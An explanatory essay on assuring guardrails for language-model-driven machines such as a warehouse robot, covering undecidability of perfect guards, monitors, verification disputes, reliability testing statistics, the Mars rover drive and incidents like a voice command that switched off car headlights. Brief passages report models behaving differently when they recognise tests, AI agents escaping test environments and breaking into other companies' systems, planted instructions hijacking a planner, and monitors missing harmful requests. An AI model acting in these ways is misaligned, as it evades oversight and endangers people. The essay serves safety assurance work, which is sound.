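In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) work out when engineers could improve a guardrail until it made no mistakes. Their preprint is version 0.1, dated 5 November 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check it. But the mathematics follows from well-known theorems by Turing, Gödel and Rice, and Amer and colleagues acknowledge that several of their results are close to existing ones.

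Here, a policy is a set of forbidden outputs, and a guard is a program that reads each output, always finishes, and either blocks the output or passes it. A guard that blocks everything lets no forbidden output through but makes the model useless. A perfect guard blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one.

The main theorem is about generators that can emit any finite string of text. Such a generator has a perfect guard only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some program can determine, for every string, whether the policy forbids it. That program can then serve as the guard.

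A policy can have a perfect guard only if some program can decide, for every string, whether the policy forbids it. Suppose somebody has a perfect guard and wants to check a particular string. They run the generator on every possible prompt, with every possible outcome of its random choices, until it emits that string. The search always ends, because the generator can emit any string. They then give the guard the string and the prompt that produced it, and the guard's verdict is correct by assumption. The search and the guard together therefore form a program that decides the policy.

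Any guard for an undecidable policy gets infinitely many strings wrong. If it got only finitely many wrong, even a billion, attaching a list of corrections would make it perfect, and the theorem rules that out.

Undecidable policies can look ordinary. Suppose a language model writes control code for the warehouse, and the policy forbids every program that would ever release a pallet over the walkway. A program might run a long calculation and release a pallet there when the calculation ends. To judge this program from its text, a guard has to determine whether the calculation ends, and Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do this for every calculation.

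The theorem matters less in practice than it may seem to. Commercial language models stop at a length limit, so they can emit only finitely many strings. The theorem doesn't apply to them, because a perfect guard exists in principle as a list of all forbidden outputs, though the list would be impossibly long. Engineers can also restrict the programs the model may write. If every program must finish within a known number of steps, a guard can run each one to completion in a simulator and observe what it does.

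The theorem also gives no information about how often a guard errs in use, because infinitely many mistakes may all involve strings that hardly ever come up. Amer and colleagues show that for any fixed pattern of use and any target error rate above zero, however small, there is a guard that blocks every forbidden output and wrongly blocks permitted ones less often than that rate, but they don't show how to build it. An owner who wants to know a real guardrail's error rate has to measure it.

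### Stopping actions instead of judging text

A monitor's task is easier than a guard's because a monitor observes a program's actions as they happen and can stop the program before the next one. It can enforce the rule about pallets by stopping the program just before it releases a pallet over the walkway, without having to determine whether the long calculation will end. It never interferes with a program that wouldn't have broken the rule.

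Amer and colleagues prove that a perfect monitor for a rule exists if and only if a program can decide whether a sequence of actions breaks that rule. If the rule is a fixed list of forbidden actions, the program only has to check whether the next action is on the list. The monitor must observe every action and be able to stop each one, so the guarantee would not hold if a second cable to the motors bypassed it.

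For machines, this is a good argument for checking commands where they reach the motors, instead of relying on a judgement of the plan or code in advance. Actions that hand over text are an exception. If the robot sends a program to another machine, a monitor on the robot would face the same difficulty, because it would have to judge the program from its text. A monitor on the other machine would avoid this.

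However, the theorem doesn't fully apply to physical machines. Stopping a program prevents its next action, but a moving robot takes time to brake, so its monitor has to look ahead, as a Simplex monitor does.

The robot also has no "hit somebody" command to forbid, so engineers have to replace the rule they care about with one about measured quantities, such as "don't exceed 0.8 metres per second when the scanner reads less than 1.3 metres". Even if a monitor enforces the replacement rule perfectly, the robot can still hit a person the scanner missed.

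### From the program to the warehouse floor

To prove that the robot won't hit people, engineers also have to describe the physical world in mathematics. Researchers have done this for some machines with small neural controllers. For a car's emergency braking system, for example, they combined the network with equations for the car's motion and proved that the two together were safe.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, October 2026) is a research agenda for machines that contain a language model. It grew out of a seminar in Japan and reports no new experiments. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues regard full verification of general-purpose models as remote, and point out that for many open-ended tasks it is hard even to write down what the model should do. They recommend proving things about the smaller parts around the model,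 such as guardrails, the description of the scene that the planner works from, and the steps that translate one representation into another.

Each part gets a contract that lists what it assumes and what it guarantees in return. In the warehouse, the contracts might look like this:

- The scanner reports distances to within 0.1 metres, provided that its lens is clean.
- The speed filter keeps the robot slow enough to stop, provided that distances are correct to within 0.1 metres.
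- The brakes slow the robot by at least 1.6 metres per second squared, provided that the floor is dry.

Engineers can then prove that one part's contract guarantees what the next part's contract assumes. If the warehouse replaces the scanner, they need to check the new one against the scanner's contract but may not have to redo the other proofs.

The proof does not cover the lens or the floor. If spilled water reduces the robot's braking to 0.8 metres per second squared, its stopping distance rises from 0.95 metres to 1.4 metres, with the same delay and margin. The proof contains no error, but it assumes a dry floor. Zheng and colleagues describe a similar failure in which a pedestrian is missing from the machine's description of the scene.

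The mathematical description of a machine can be several approximations removed from the machine. In the smallest problem in the verification contest, a small neural network stands in for the drone, and researchers trained that network to imitate simplified equations of a drone. A proof of stability therefore applies to an imitation of a simplified drone.

To narrow this gap, Zheng and colleagues propose that each part pass on how uncertain its information is and where it came from, so that later parts don't treat a guess as a fact. They also propose testing for situations in which a contract's assumptions fail, and using a Simplex monitor to step in when they fail during operation. They want researchers to start with small guardrails and other parts that software can check, and to attempt direct proofs about language models only much later. They call unrestricted verification a worthwhile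 long-term challenge, but don't think it has to be achieved before machines can be safe.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more ambitious use of proof, in which an AI system comes with a certificate that anybody can check. To produce one, engineers need a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings, so it is broader than the map a robot stores. The verifier proves that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification or its chance of violating it stays below a stated figure.

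Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that a proof is about symbols, so it can establish only what happens in a model of the world, and such models are rough approximations. He adds that for the dangers that worry people most, such as an AI system that helps to create a disease, the model would have to describe living cells and human behaviour in far more detail than anyone can measure. He also doubts that a product could come with a useful certificate, because a buyer can check the mathematics on a laptop but has to inspect the machine to find out whether its brakes are worn.

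Supporters of guaranteed safe AI accept that their guarantees depend on a world model, but argue that the model needn't be exact if it is cautious. In the warehouse, engineers could assume that the brakes slow the robot by anywhere from 0.8 to 1.6 metres per second squared, and prove that it stops in time across the whole range. The robot would then need 1.4 metres of clear floor at full speed, even when the floor is dry. Civil engineers similarly design bridges with simplified equations and generous margins. Supporters also suggest comparing the world model's predictions with sensor readings during operation, and switching to a fallback when they differ.

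Both replies help, but neither fully answers Dickson. Somebody has to choose the range, and oil on the floor could fall outside it. Comparing the world model with the sensors would show that the robot is braking badly, though perhaps only once it has begun to slide. The comparison also wouldn't help if both the model and the sensors had missed a person.

Dickson's objection matters more when the proof has to describe more of the world. It seems very hard to overcome for an AI system that could affect a whole society. But the world model for a robot in a fenced aisle may need only a few quantities, most of which a technician can measure. The owner can then use the proof to see which assumptions to keep checking, such as the state of the floor, the brakes and the scanner. This is useful, though it falls well short of a guarantee that nobody will be hurt.

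The largest public attempt to put the idea into practice is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began with a budget of £59 million and Dalrymple as its director. ARIA planned to fund tools for writing world models and specifications, AI systems that would use the tools, and trials in areas such as electricity networks. In late 2025 it dropped its plan to fund a new organisation for the AI systems and focused more on the tools. The change fits with the progress of commercial models, which had become much better at formal proof by then. No machine run by a language model appears to have received the kind of certificate that Dalrymple and colleagues proposed.

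## How much testing would justify relying on a guardrail?

The proof behind the warehouse robot's speed filter assumes a clean lens and a dry floor, and nobody can yet prove much about the language model the filter constrains, so the owner also has to test the guardrail. Engineers might repeatedly push a dummy into the robot's path and count how often the robot stops in time. Even if it stops every time, the owner has to decide how many successes are enough.

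### The 3/*p* rule

Suppose a guardrail fails on a fraction *p* of demands, and each result is independent of the others. The guardrail then handles *n* demands in a row with probability (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. If *p* is 10%, it will pass ten tests in a row about 35% of the time, so ten successes are weak evidence that the failure rate is below 10%. It will pass 29 in a row less than 5% of the time. After 29 successes, engineers can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the guardrail fails on fewer than 10% of demands. The 95% means that a guardrail with a failure rate of 10% or more would fail at least once in at least 95% of such test series.

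For other failure rates, *n* has to be large enough that

(1 − *p*)*ⁿ* ≤ 0.05, which means *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. So *n* is about 3/*p*.

IEC 61508, the main international standard for functional safety, sorts protective functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). For protection that has to act no more than once a year, each level covers a range of failure probabilities. The last column gives the number of tests a function would have to pass, with no failures, to show with 95% confidence that its failure probability is below the upper limit of the range.

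| Level | Chance of failure per demand | Successful tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 29 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 299 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | about 30,000 |

If a warehouse has 50 robots and each causes ten demands a year, a failure rate of 1% means five failures a year, and 0.01% means one in twenty years. (At ten demands a year per robot, IEC 61508 would set its limits per hour of operation instead, but the same arithmetic applies to hours.)

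If the guardrail fails one test and the engineers don't change it, they need about 4.7/*p* tests in total instead of 3/*p*, or roughly 470 to support a limit of 1%.

Ordinary operation is a slow way to collect this evidence. A robot that has worked for a year without touching anyone may have faced only ten demands, and at that rate 299 demands would take about thirty years. The thousands of trips on which nobody came near the robot don't count, because they didn't test the guardrail.

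### What RoboGuard's 35 trials support

RoboGuard checks a robot's plans against rules that a language model has written. It let no unsafe plan through in 35 trials on a real robot. At 95% confidence, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/35), or 8.2%, so the trials can't rule out that RoboGuard misses one unsafe plan in thirteen.

Even that figure assumes 35 independent trials, but *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* used five rewordings of each of seven harmful behaviours. If RoboGuard treats all rewordings of a behaviour alike, there were only seven independent trials, and the limit rises to 35%. The correct limit is probably between the two figures.

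In simulation, 2.3% of unsafe plans got through, while none did in the tests on the real robot. The simulated rate is the better estimate because there were far more simulated tests. The researchers attribute the real robot's result to easier scenarios, since they could make the simulated ones increasingly difficult.

It also matters whether each trial was a demand, meaning a case where the guardrail was needed to stop an unsafe plan. When people directly asked the real robot to do harm, its planner refused every time even without RoboGuard, so those requests didn't test the guardrail. The 35 trials do count, because under attack the unguarded planner produced an unsafe plan every time.

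### When tests differ from use

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) lists some demanding conditions for showing a failure rate of one in 1,000 by testing. The tests have to be a random sample of the demands that occur in use. The test equipment has to reproduce the real environment, and whatever judges the results has to do so correctly.

The first condition is easy to break without noticing. Suppose the robot's guardrail fails on 0.1% of demands when the person in the way is standing, and on 20% when the person is kneeling. If the engineers test only with an upright dummy, the guardrail has a 74% chance of passing 299 tests in a row, and if it does, they will claim a failure rate below 1%. If one demand in five in the warehouse involves a person kneeling to reach a low shelf, the actual rate is 4.1%. More tests with the same dummy would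 make the engineers more confident in the wrong failure rate.

The rule also assumes that demands arrive more or less at random. Somebody who wants the robot to cause harm will look for an instruction that gets past the guardrail and can then reuse it, so a guardrail that fails on one random instruction in 10,000 may fail every time for that person. Developers often hire people to search for such instructions, a practice called red teaming. Red teaming can show that a weakness exists, but finding none doesn't yield a failure rate, because the searchers weren't sampling ordinary demands. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) classes red teaming as a weak form of assurance and criticizes corporate and national safety frameworks for relying on such methods.

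Updates are another problem, because the count of successful tests may not carry over to a new version of the model. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a bad repair to ordinary software can make it worse by any amount, and they see no way to regain confidence except to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure. Suppose the warehouse stages 20 demands a day and the model's developer releases an update every 60 days. The engineers can then run at most 1,200 tests on each version, so they can never claim a failure rate below 0.25%.

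An independent safety layer largely avoids this. If it meets the conditions that Wan and colleagues set out, its worst-case failure probability doesn't depend on the model, so engineers can keep adding to their earlier test count after a model update. They should still check how often the new model triggers the layer, and in what situations, because the layer's tests may have used a different mix of demands.

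Some language models also recognise when they are being tested and behave differently than in ordinary use. This affects any guardrail that depends on a model's behaviour, but not a gate switch. Engineers can make tests harder to recognise by replaying instructions and sensor readings from real shifts, although they can't easily confirm that this has worked.

### Why testing can't establish very low failure rates

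Aircraft engineers have long known that very low failure rates take too long to measure by testing. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a flight computer that is allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. If engineers tested one copy with that failure rate until it failed, they would expect to wait more than a million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait would still be 114 years, and a single failure would be far too little data for a good estimate of the failure rate.

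The targets for road vehicles are similar. One engineer interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) works on driver-assistance systems that may fail at most 10⁻⁸ times per hour. By the 3/*p* rule, showing this by testing alone would take 300 million failure-free hours, or about 34,000 years of continuous driving.

Testing can take far too long even if engineers repair each fault as it appears. Butler and Finelli examined a program for which researchers had recorded the failure rate after each repair. The first few repairs cut the chance of failure per input from 98% to less than 0.1%. They optimistically assumed that this trend would continue until the program met the aircraft target. Even on that assumption, engineers would have to remove 23 faults, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

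Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress from fixing faults slows because the faults that cause failures most often show up first. Each later fault takes longer to find, and repairing it prevents fewer failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

Language models may be an extreme case. Bloomfield and Rushby's *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025) argues that further training can't remove all harmful outputs, because there are "huge numbers of individually rare defects". Suppose a model has 10,000 defects, each of which causes a failure once in ten million demands. Its overall failure rate is then 0.1%. In 3,000 tests, engineers would find about three of these defects. If they repaired all three perfectly, 9,997 would remain and the failure rate would hardly change.

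According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its strictest level, but also recognises how difficult it is to demonstrate extremely high reliability that way.

Most warehouses don't need the reliability of a flight computer. With 20 staged demands a day, engineers can gather enough evidence to support a claimed failure rate of 1% in about two weeks, 0.1% in 150 days and 0.01% in four years. The limit on what testing can show depends on the system and on how many tests its owner can run. Other researchers have sometimes credited Littlewood and Strigini with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, but Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reject this reading in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*.

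### What earlier evidence adds

Engineers who know nothing about a machine except that it has run without failure can't predict very far ahead. Littlewood and Strigini show that after *t*₀ hours without a failure, the chance of a further *t* hours without one is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

So a year without a failure gives even odds of another such year. It gives a 95% chance of only about 19 more days.

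Engineers usually know more about a system than its test results. They may have inspected the design, proved some of its properties and used the same parts before. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a method called conservative Bayesian inference for combining this knowledge with tests. If engineers are already 95% confident that a system has no faults, *n* hours without a failure make it likely that it will run another 10*n* hours without one.

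Nearly all of that confidence comes from the earlier evidence, and the tests add a little. With no earlier evidence, the formula above gives only a 9% chance of another 10*n* hours without a failure. Suppose instead there is a 95% chance that the system has no faults, and that otherwise it fails at some constant but unknown rate. Whatever that rate is, the chance of another 10*n* hours without a failure is at least 96%. But it would have been at least 95% without any testing, because a system with no faults never fails. Littlewood and Strigini reached much the same conclusion in 1993, and they insisted that such strong prior beliefs need a scientific foundation.

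Several people can read a short braking program in full, and a proof checker can confirm that it does what they intended, so 95% confidence that it has no faults may be reasonable. Nobody can inspect a language model in this way, and Bloomfield and Rushby consider the understanding this would require infeasible at present. If the braking program and a language model used as a guardrail have both passed 3,000 tests, the owner therefore has better reason to rely on the braking program.

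Confidence in the program doesn't extend to its requirements, though. Bloomfield and Rushby say that no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from software that failed to meet its safety requirements. Investigators have traced the failures to the requirements, or to the assumptions and hazard analysis behind them. In the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, the designers hadn't accounted for a single faulty sensor misleading the flight software. Tests based on incomplete requirements will usually have the same gaps. If nobody at the warehouse has thought about people kneeling, there will be no requirement about them and probably no test.

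### Staged deployment

Owners can also start with a few machines and use the experience they gain to justify adding more. A manufacturer that will eventually sell thousands of robots doesn't need confidence in all their operating hours at the start. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, a system needs assurance for a billion hours over its lifetime but only 100,000 hours in its first year, because few copies are in use. With the tenfold gain from earlier evidence, 10,000 hours of testing would be enough to begin. Ten machines running day and night could complete that in six weeks. A first year without failures then supports a second year with more machines, and so on.

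The safety researcher Philip Koopman has objected that the people around the first machines bear more risk than those who come later. Bloomfield and Rushby agree, but consider this ethical as long as the estimated risk is tolerable from the start. Koopman accepts the method when it starts from well-founded confidence in the design, but rejects it when it relies only on tests and accumulated experience.

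The reasoning also assumes that the future will resemble the past. A warehouse might sensibly run its robots for six months at night, when the aisles are almost empty, before running them during the day. But the night shifts would place few demands on the guardrail, and hardly any involving people. A good record at night would be useful evidence about wheels, brakes and software crashes, but the count of demands like those in the daytime would still be close to zero.

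Aviation learns more from its experience by investigating incidents that harmed nobody. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Peter Bishop in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet considerably safer in the long run, even if the fleet keeps flying after a fault is found and some repairs are imperfect. A warehouse could do something similar by recording each time the guardrail activated and how much distance was left when the robot stopped. If the robot usually stops with 20 centimetres to spare and has recently been stopping with five, someone can check the brakes before anyone gets hurt. The owner could also use the log to count the actual number of demands, since the 3/*p* rule is hard to use without it.

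### Simulation as evidence

A computer can run 30,000 simulated demands overnight. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged in 2011 that cheaper computing had made very long test series feasible. They added that the doubt then becomes whether the simulated environment is accurate and whether the software that judges each result can be trusted.

This doubt can be large, as Jäger and colleagues' tests of a wheeled robot show. The robot had no violations in 4,000 simulated runs, which by the 3/*p* rule would support a failure rate below 0.075%. With the same monitor setting, however, the real robot broke its limit 27 times in 48 interventions.

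Engineers can measure how often the simulator is wrong by repeating a random sample of simulated demands on the real machine. If the outcomes agree in 299 cases out of 299, they can say with 95% confidence that the simulator is wrong about fewer than 1% of demands. Even if the other 30,000 simulated demands put the simulated failure rate below 0.01%, the real robot could still fail on nearly 1% of demands, because the simulator could be wrong about that many. Simulation is still useful for finding faults and for trying situations too dangerous to stage with people.

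### Checking each plan on Mars

Engineers can sometimes check each of a model's plans before the machine carries it out, so they don't have to predict how often the plans will be bad. In December 2025, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which operates the Perseverance rover for NASA, did this for two drives on Mars. Human planners normally study the terrain and mark a route with waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. For these drives, Anthropic's Claude, a language model that can interpret images, chose the waypoints using orbital images and slope data. The rover drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

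Before sending the commands, the engineers ran them through a "digital twin", a virtual replica of the rover, and verified more than 500,000 telemetry variables. NASA says this was to make sure the instructions were fully compatible with the rover's flight software. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that the simulation checked the rover's projected positions and predicted hazards along the route. The number of variables shows how detailed the check was, not how many times the model was tested.

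The two accounts differ somewhat on the role of people. NASA says that the AI created a safe route "without the input of human route planners". Anthropic says that JPL's engineers reviewed the plans and made minor changes. At one narrow corridor, images taken from the ground showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly, and the rover's drivers divided the route more precisely than the model had. Neither NASA nor Anthropic says who gave final approval.

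Two successful drives are very weak statistical evidence, since they are compatible with a failure rate of up to 78%. The engineers had a better reason to send these plans, because they had examined them and found them acceptable.

Several features of the task made this possible. The rover stands still while people on Earth check its next drive, and the rocks and slopes don't move, so a check that takes hours does no harm. JPL has years of driving data and uses the simulation every day, and the rover can steer around obstacles between waypoints by itself. The simulation can't include everything, and an earlier rover, Spirit, drove into soft sand in 2009 and never got out.

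Slow tasks are also easier to test in bulk. Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to show their one-in-a-billion reliability if each test took a tenth of a second. A system that handles ten inputs per second would need over a million years of testing, but one that handles a single input per day would need only 1.3 years, because it makes so few decisions during a ten-hour mission. They warn that this is optimistic, since tests of slow systems usually take longer and someone has to check each answer.

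Checking every plan can also reduce the amount of testing, but only if the check is no more likely to fail on the plans that the model gets wrong. In that case, if a model writes a bad plan once in 100 attempts and the check misses one bad plan in 100, only one plan in 10,000 should be both bad and approved. Engineers could support each rate with 299 tests, instead of testing the combination 30,000 times. However, Littlewood and Strigini point to experiments in which programs written by separate teams for the same task failed together more often than chance would predict. One reason is that some inputs are difficult for every program. If 1% of routes cross soft sand that neither the model nor the simulation can detect, 1% of the plans will be both bad and approved. At the sand ripples, JPL's engineers could improve on the model's route because they had images that the model hadn't seen.

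The warehouse could copy part of this procedure. Before the robot sets off, software could simulate the route and check that the robot fits between the shelves, that the load stays under the sprinkler pipes and that the battery will last. The check stays valid for the shelves because they don't move, but the speed filter and the brakes have to handle anyone who walks into the aisle afterwards.

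## Which failures are hard to foresee?

Engineers can test for a failure, or prove that it won't happen, only if they have thought of it. Worn brakes and a dead scanner are easy to think of because a part stops working. When a language model runs the machine, harm may come from outdated information, an ambiguous word or two steps in the wrong order, even if every part works as designed.

### How a silent failure happens

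The warehouse robot's out-of-date map can cause a silent failure. In Or's account, the map shows a clear aisle although something now blocks part of it, so the planner proposes a shortcut through the aisle. The language check finds nothing malicious in the instruction, the motor controller accepts the speed, and the robot drives in. (Or published the review in his company's name, and it makes the case for a separate layer that authorises machines' actions, so he may have a commercial interest in the problem.)

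Engineers could quite easily write a rough check of the map's age. People walk at about 1.4 metres per second, so a map that is *t* seconds old locates a person only to within about 1.4*t* metres. After three seconds that is 4.2 metres, over four times the robot's stopping distance. The check could lower the robot's permitted speed as the map ages.

Or's formal definition of silent failure also covers actions that hurt nobody. A silent failure occurs when the guardrail authorises an action that is unsafe in the machine's true surroundings or that the evidence was too weak to justify. If the guardrail lets a robot drive through an aisle on the basis of an hour-old map, that is a silent failure even if the aisle is empty. Engineers can therefore look for silent failures before an accident happens, by searching the logs for movements that relied on old maps.

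The warehouse case is an illustration, and the real accidents Or cites involved older automated vehicles, not language models. *When "No Worries" Went Wrong* (Khalastchi, 2026) describes a real but harmless example. A host asked an office robot called Alice to tell him when a visitor arrived. Alice drove up and announced the visitor about ninety seconds after he arrived, when the two men were already talking. The robot had detected the right event and completed its task, but its software did not check whether the message was still needed.

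Programmers have long known this kind of error, in which software checks a fact and acts on it later, when it may no longer be true. Khalastchi recommends making the decision as late as possible and recording the task's purpose. He also warns against letting a robot silently cancel an instruction based on a guess about its purpose, since the host might have wanted a formal announcement.

### A command for the wrong device

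At night on 25 February 2026, a Lynk & Co car in China crashed into a motorway barrier. According to Caixin Global's *Smart Car That Mistakenly Turned Off Headlights Sparks Safety Debate* (2026), the car's voice recognition system had misinterpreted a command to turn off the reading lights and turned off the headlights instead. A company executive, Mu Jun, confirmed the incident, according to Ismail's *Driver Crashes After Unintentionally Disabling Headlights With a Voice Command* (2026). It is unclear whether a language model interpreted the command, but one could make the same mistake.

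Owners of other electric cars then tried similar commands. Ismail reports that most of the cars blocked commands that named the headlights, but some models accepted an ambiguous command about all the lights. Those models apparently restricted certain requests, when they needed to restrict the headlights themselves. Gasgoo's *When Voice Can Turn Off Headlights, Who Controls Safety?* (2026) describes a better design, in which the car checks its speed and whether it is dark before it turns off the lights. A check at the headlight switch works for every wording, including those nobody has thought of.

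Speakers often don't name the device they mean. In *OmniSmartHome*, Jung, Yoo and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on spoken requests to a smart home, in 1,360 simulated scenes and 272 recorded in real rooms. The models did well when the speaker named the device, but much worse when the models had to work it out from a pointing hand, a humming noise, a phrase such as "on my right" or the identity of the person saying "my room". Six of the models generally did better when given separate tools for tasks such as estimating where a hand was pointing, along with guidance on when to use them.

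If a warehouse supervisor points at a pallet and says "move that one", a plan to move its neighbour may break no rule, because the robot is allowed to move both. The robot could read back the pallet's number and wait for confirmation, although this would take a few seconds each time. A good way to expose this failure in tests is to score the choice of device separately from the operation, as Jung and colleagues did.

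Small changes in wording can also matter when it is clear which object a command refers to. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which a robot could behave differently when told to "grab" rather than "pick up" the same red ball. A supervisor who has used one phrase safely for months would have little reason to expect a different result from the other.

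### When refusing does the harm

Global Times reports that the driver of the Lynk & Co car tried to turn the headlights back on before the crash but failed. CleanTechnica's opinion piece *Cars Shouldn’t Control Critical Safety Systems With Chatbots* (2026) adds that the assistant said the function was temporarily unavailable. If so, the car carried out the dangerous command but blocked the command to reverse it.

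CleanTechnica blames the manufacturer for removing the physical headlight control. Owners told Gasgoo that the driver could have forced the lights on by pulling and holding the high-beam lever, but few people would work that out in the dark at motorway speed.

A rule that ignored all voice commands about headlights while the car was moving would have prevented the first error but caused the second. The rule needs to let voice commands turn the lights on at any time but not turn them off on a dark road. Lynk & Co's update is a step toward this, since it lets drivers turn the headlights off only by hand while the car is moving.

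A similar mistake is easy to make in a warehouse. Suppose a guardrail forbids a robot from moving while a person is within half a metre. The rule is sensible almost all the time, but if the robot has pinned somebody against a shelf, the rule keeps that person trapped. The designers need to let the robot move slowly away from the person, or give bystanders a way to release the brakes and push it back.

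### Steps that are safe one at a time

In one household task, Farag and colleagues asked language models to microwave a plate with a slice of potato on it. A metal spoon was already in the microwave, a metal knife lay on one of the plates, and a different plate was made of metal. Any of these, like the spoon left in the bowl in the earlier example, could cause a fire even if each step was harmless on its own.

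The number of combinations grows quickly. The tasks averaged about 22 steps, and 22 steps contain 231 pairs and 1,540 groups of three. Farag and colleagues wrote down only 41 causes of harm, such as wiping a hot stove burner, but applying them to the objects in 181 simulated scenes produced 732,370 pairs of an action and a situation.

Engineers can avoid checking every combination by tracking the state of the room, as Farag and colleagues' simulator does. A 22-step plan then needs only 23 checks, one before each step and one at the end. This works only if the record includes the property that matters. If it lists a plate but not its material, the check will pass even when that material makes a step unsafe.

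*EMBGuard* (2026) instead trains a small model to judge how an action would interact with the hazards in a scene. Its training examples include scenes with a hazard that the action doesn't trigger, which should make the model less likely to flag an action as unsafe just because it detects a knife. Its developers report that it performs about as well as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its small size would make it easier to run on the robot, but like the simulator, it was trained on hazards that somebody chose.

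### Hazards nobody listed

One of Khalastchi's robots went to fetch coffee and left tracks in a corridor that a cleaner had just mopped. The robot couldn't detect a freshly washed floor because nobody had thought it would need to. A heavy warehouse robot could skid if it had to brake on the wet floor.

Khalastchi and his colleagues considered using a vision-language model to check whether each route was appropriate at that moment, but they didn't build this. Such a model might recognize a wet floor, a group posing for a photograph and many other things without a separate detector for each. It would also have to take the errand into account, because a robot carrying emergency equipment should probably cross the wet floor if it can do so safely.

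*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* proposes a more structured search. In this 2026 paper, a language model reviews each command before the robot acts on it. The model looks for hazards in the task, the surroundings and the user's characteristics. For each of these, it considers physical, psychological, operational and consequential harm, which makes twelve questions. When considering the user, for example, it might identify that a cup of hot tea is more dangerous for a small child.

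The method is meant to identify foreseeable hazards from a description of the scene. If the description doesn't mention that the floor is wet, the wet floor can't appear among the hazards, but the model can still list missing information, such as the floor's condition. This would be useful if the next stage then slowed the robot down.

### Two guardrails with the same weakness

Owners often respond to a weak guardrail by adding another. If each guardrail misses 1% of dangerous actions and the misses are independent, only 0.01% get past both. A common-cause failure is one fault that disables several supposedly separate protections at once. Engineers can allow for it with a fraction *β*, the share of each guardrail's failures that also defeat the other. If both fail with probability *p*, the chance that they fail together is about

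*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)².

With *p* at 1% and *β* at only 10%, this comes to 0.11%, eleven times the 0.01% for independent guardrails. The shared fault accounts for nearly all of it.

In a robot, the planner and the checker may both fail because they rely on the same sensor, such as a camera. The models may also share a weakness even when they receive good information. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random.

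Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. As models improve, a second model should therefore catch fewer of the first one's remaining errors. Kim and colleagues also had models grade each other, and found that a model overrated weaker models because it marked the mistakes they shared as correct.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of fifteen models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority often outvoted it.

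A safety system could let any one model veto an action. This would catch more dangers, but if fifteen models each wrongly objected to 5% of safe actions, and their errors were independent, the group would block 54% of safe actions.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasting. Errors by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google correlated at 0.77 on average, while human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) found that monitors tended to miss the harmful requests that the model they protected also failed to refuse, and that combining monitors helped little.

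All of these results come from text, so they don't measure how often two models would overlook the same person in an aisle. Shared errors might be more or less common there. But the results are a good reason to measure how often both models fail on the same cases before multiplying their failure rates. Adding a laser scanner and a simple braking program to a camera and a language model is likely to help more than adding a second language model.

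### Instructions from elsewhere

A planner that reads signs, labels or documents may treat text that an attacker has planted there as an instruction. Huang and colleagues count this among the three main kinds of attack on robots run by language models. A filter that checks only what the supervisor typed would miss this text.

Limits on speed and distance apply whatever text the planner receives, but they don't prevent the robot from taking the wrong pallet to the wrong place. The owner therefore also needs a rule about who may set tasks. For example, ordinary software could accept a new destination only if it matches an order from a logged-in supervisor.

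Instructions can also travel over a network, and many plants rely on isolation to keep a model away from critical equipment. During tests in 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and broke into other companies' systems. In POWER, Leo Simonovich, who heads industrial cybersecurity at Siemens Energy, calls these incidents near-misses for infrastructure. Owners therefore need to test whether a network is isolated, rather than trust a diagram, and repeat the test whenever the network changes.

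Simonovich recommends dividing networks into segments and giving each device only the access it needs, which limits the damage from a break-in even if it doesn't prevent one. In the warehouse, the computer that runs the planner shouldn't be able to change the braking monitor's settings. The owner could require someone to turn a physical key on the robot before the monitor accepts new settings, so that a network configuration mistake alone couldn't remove the protection.

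### Slow changes

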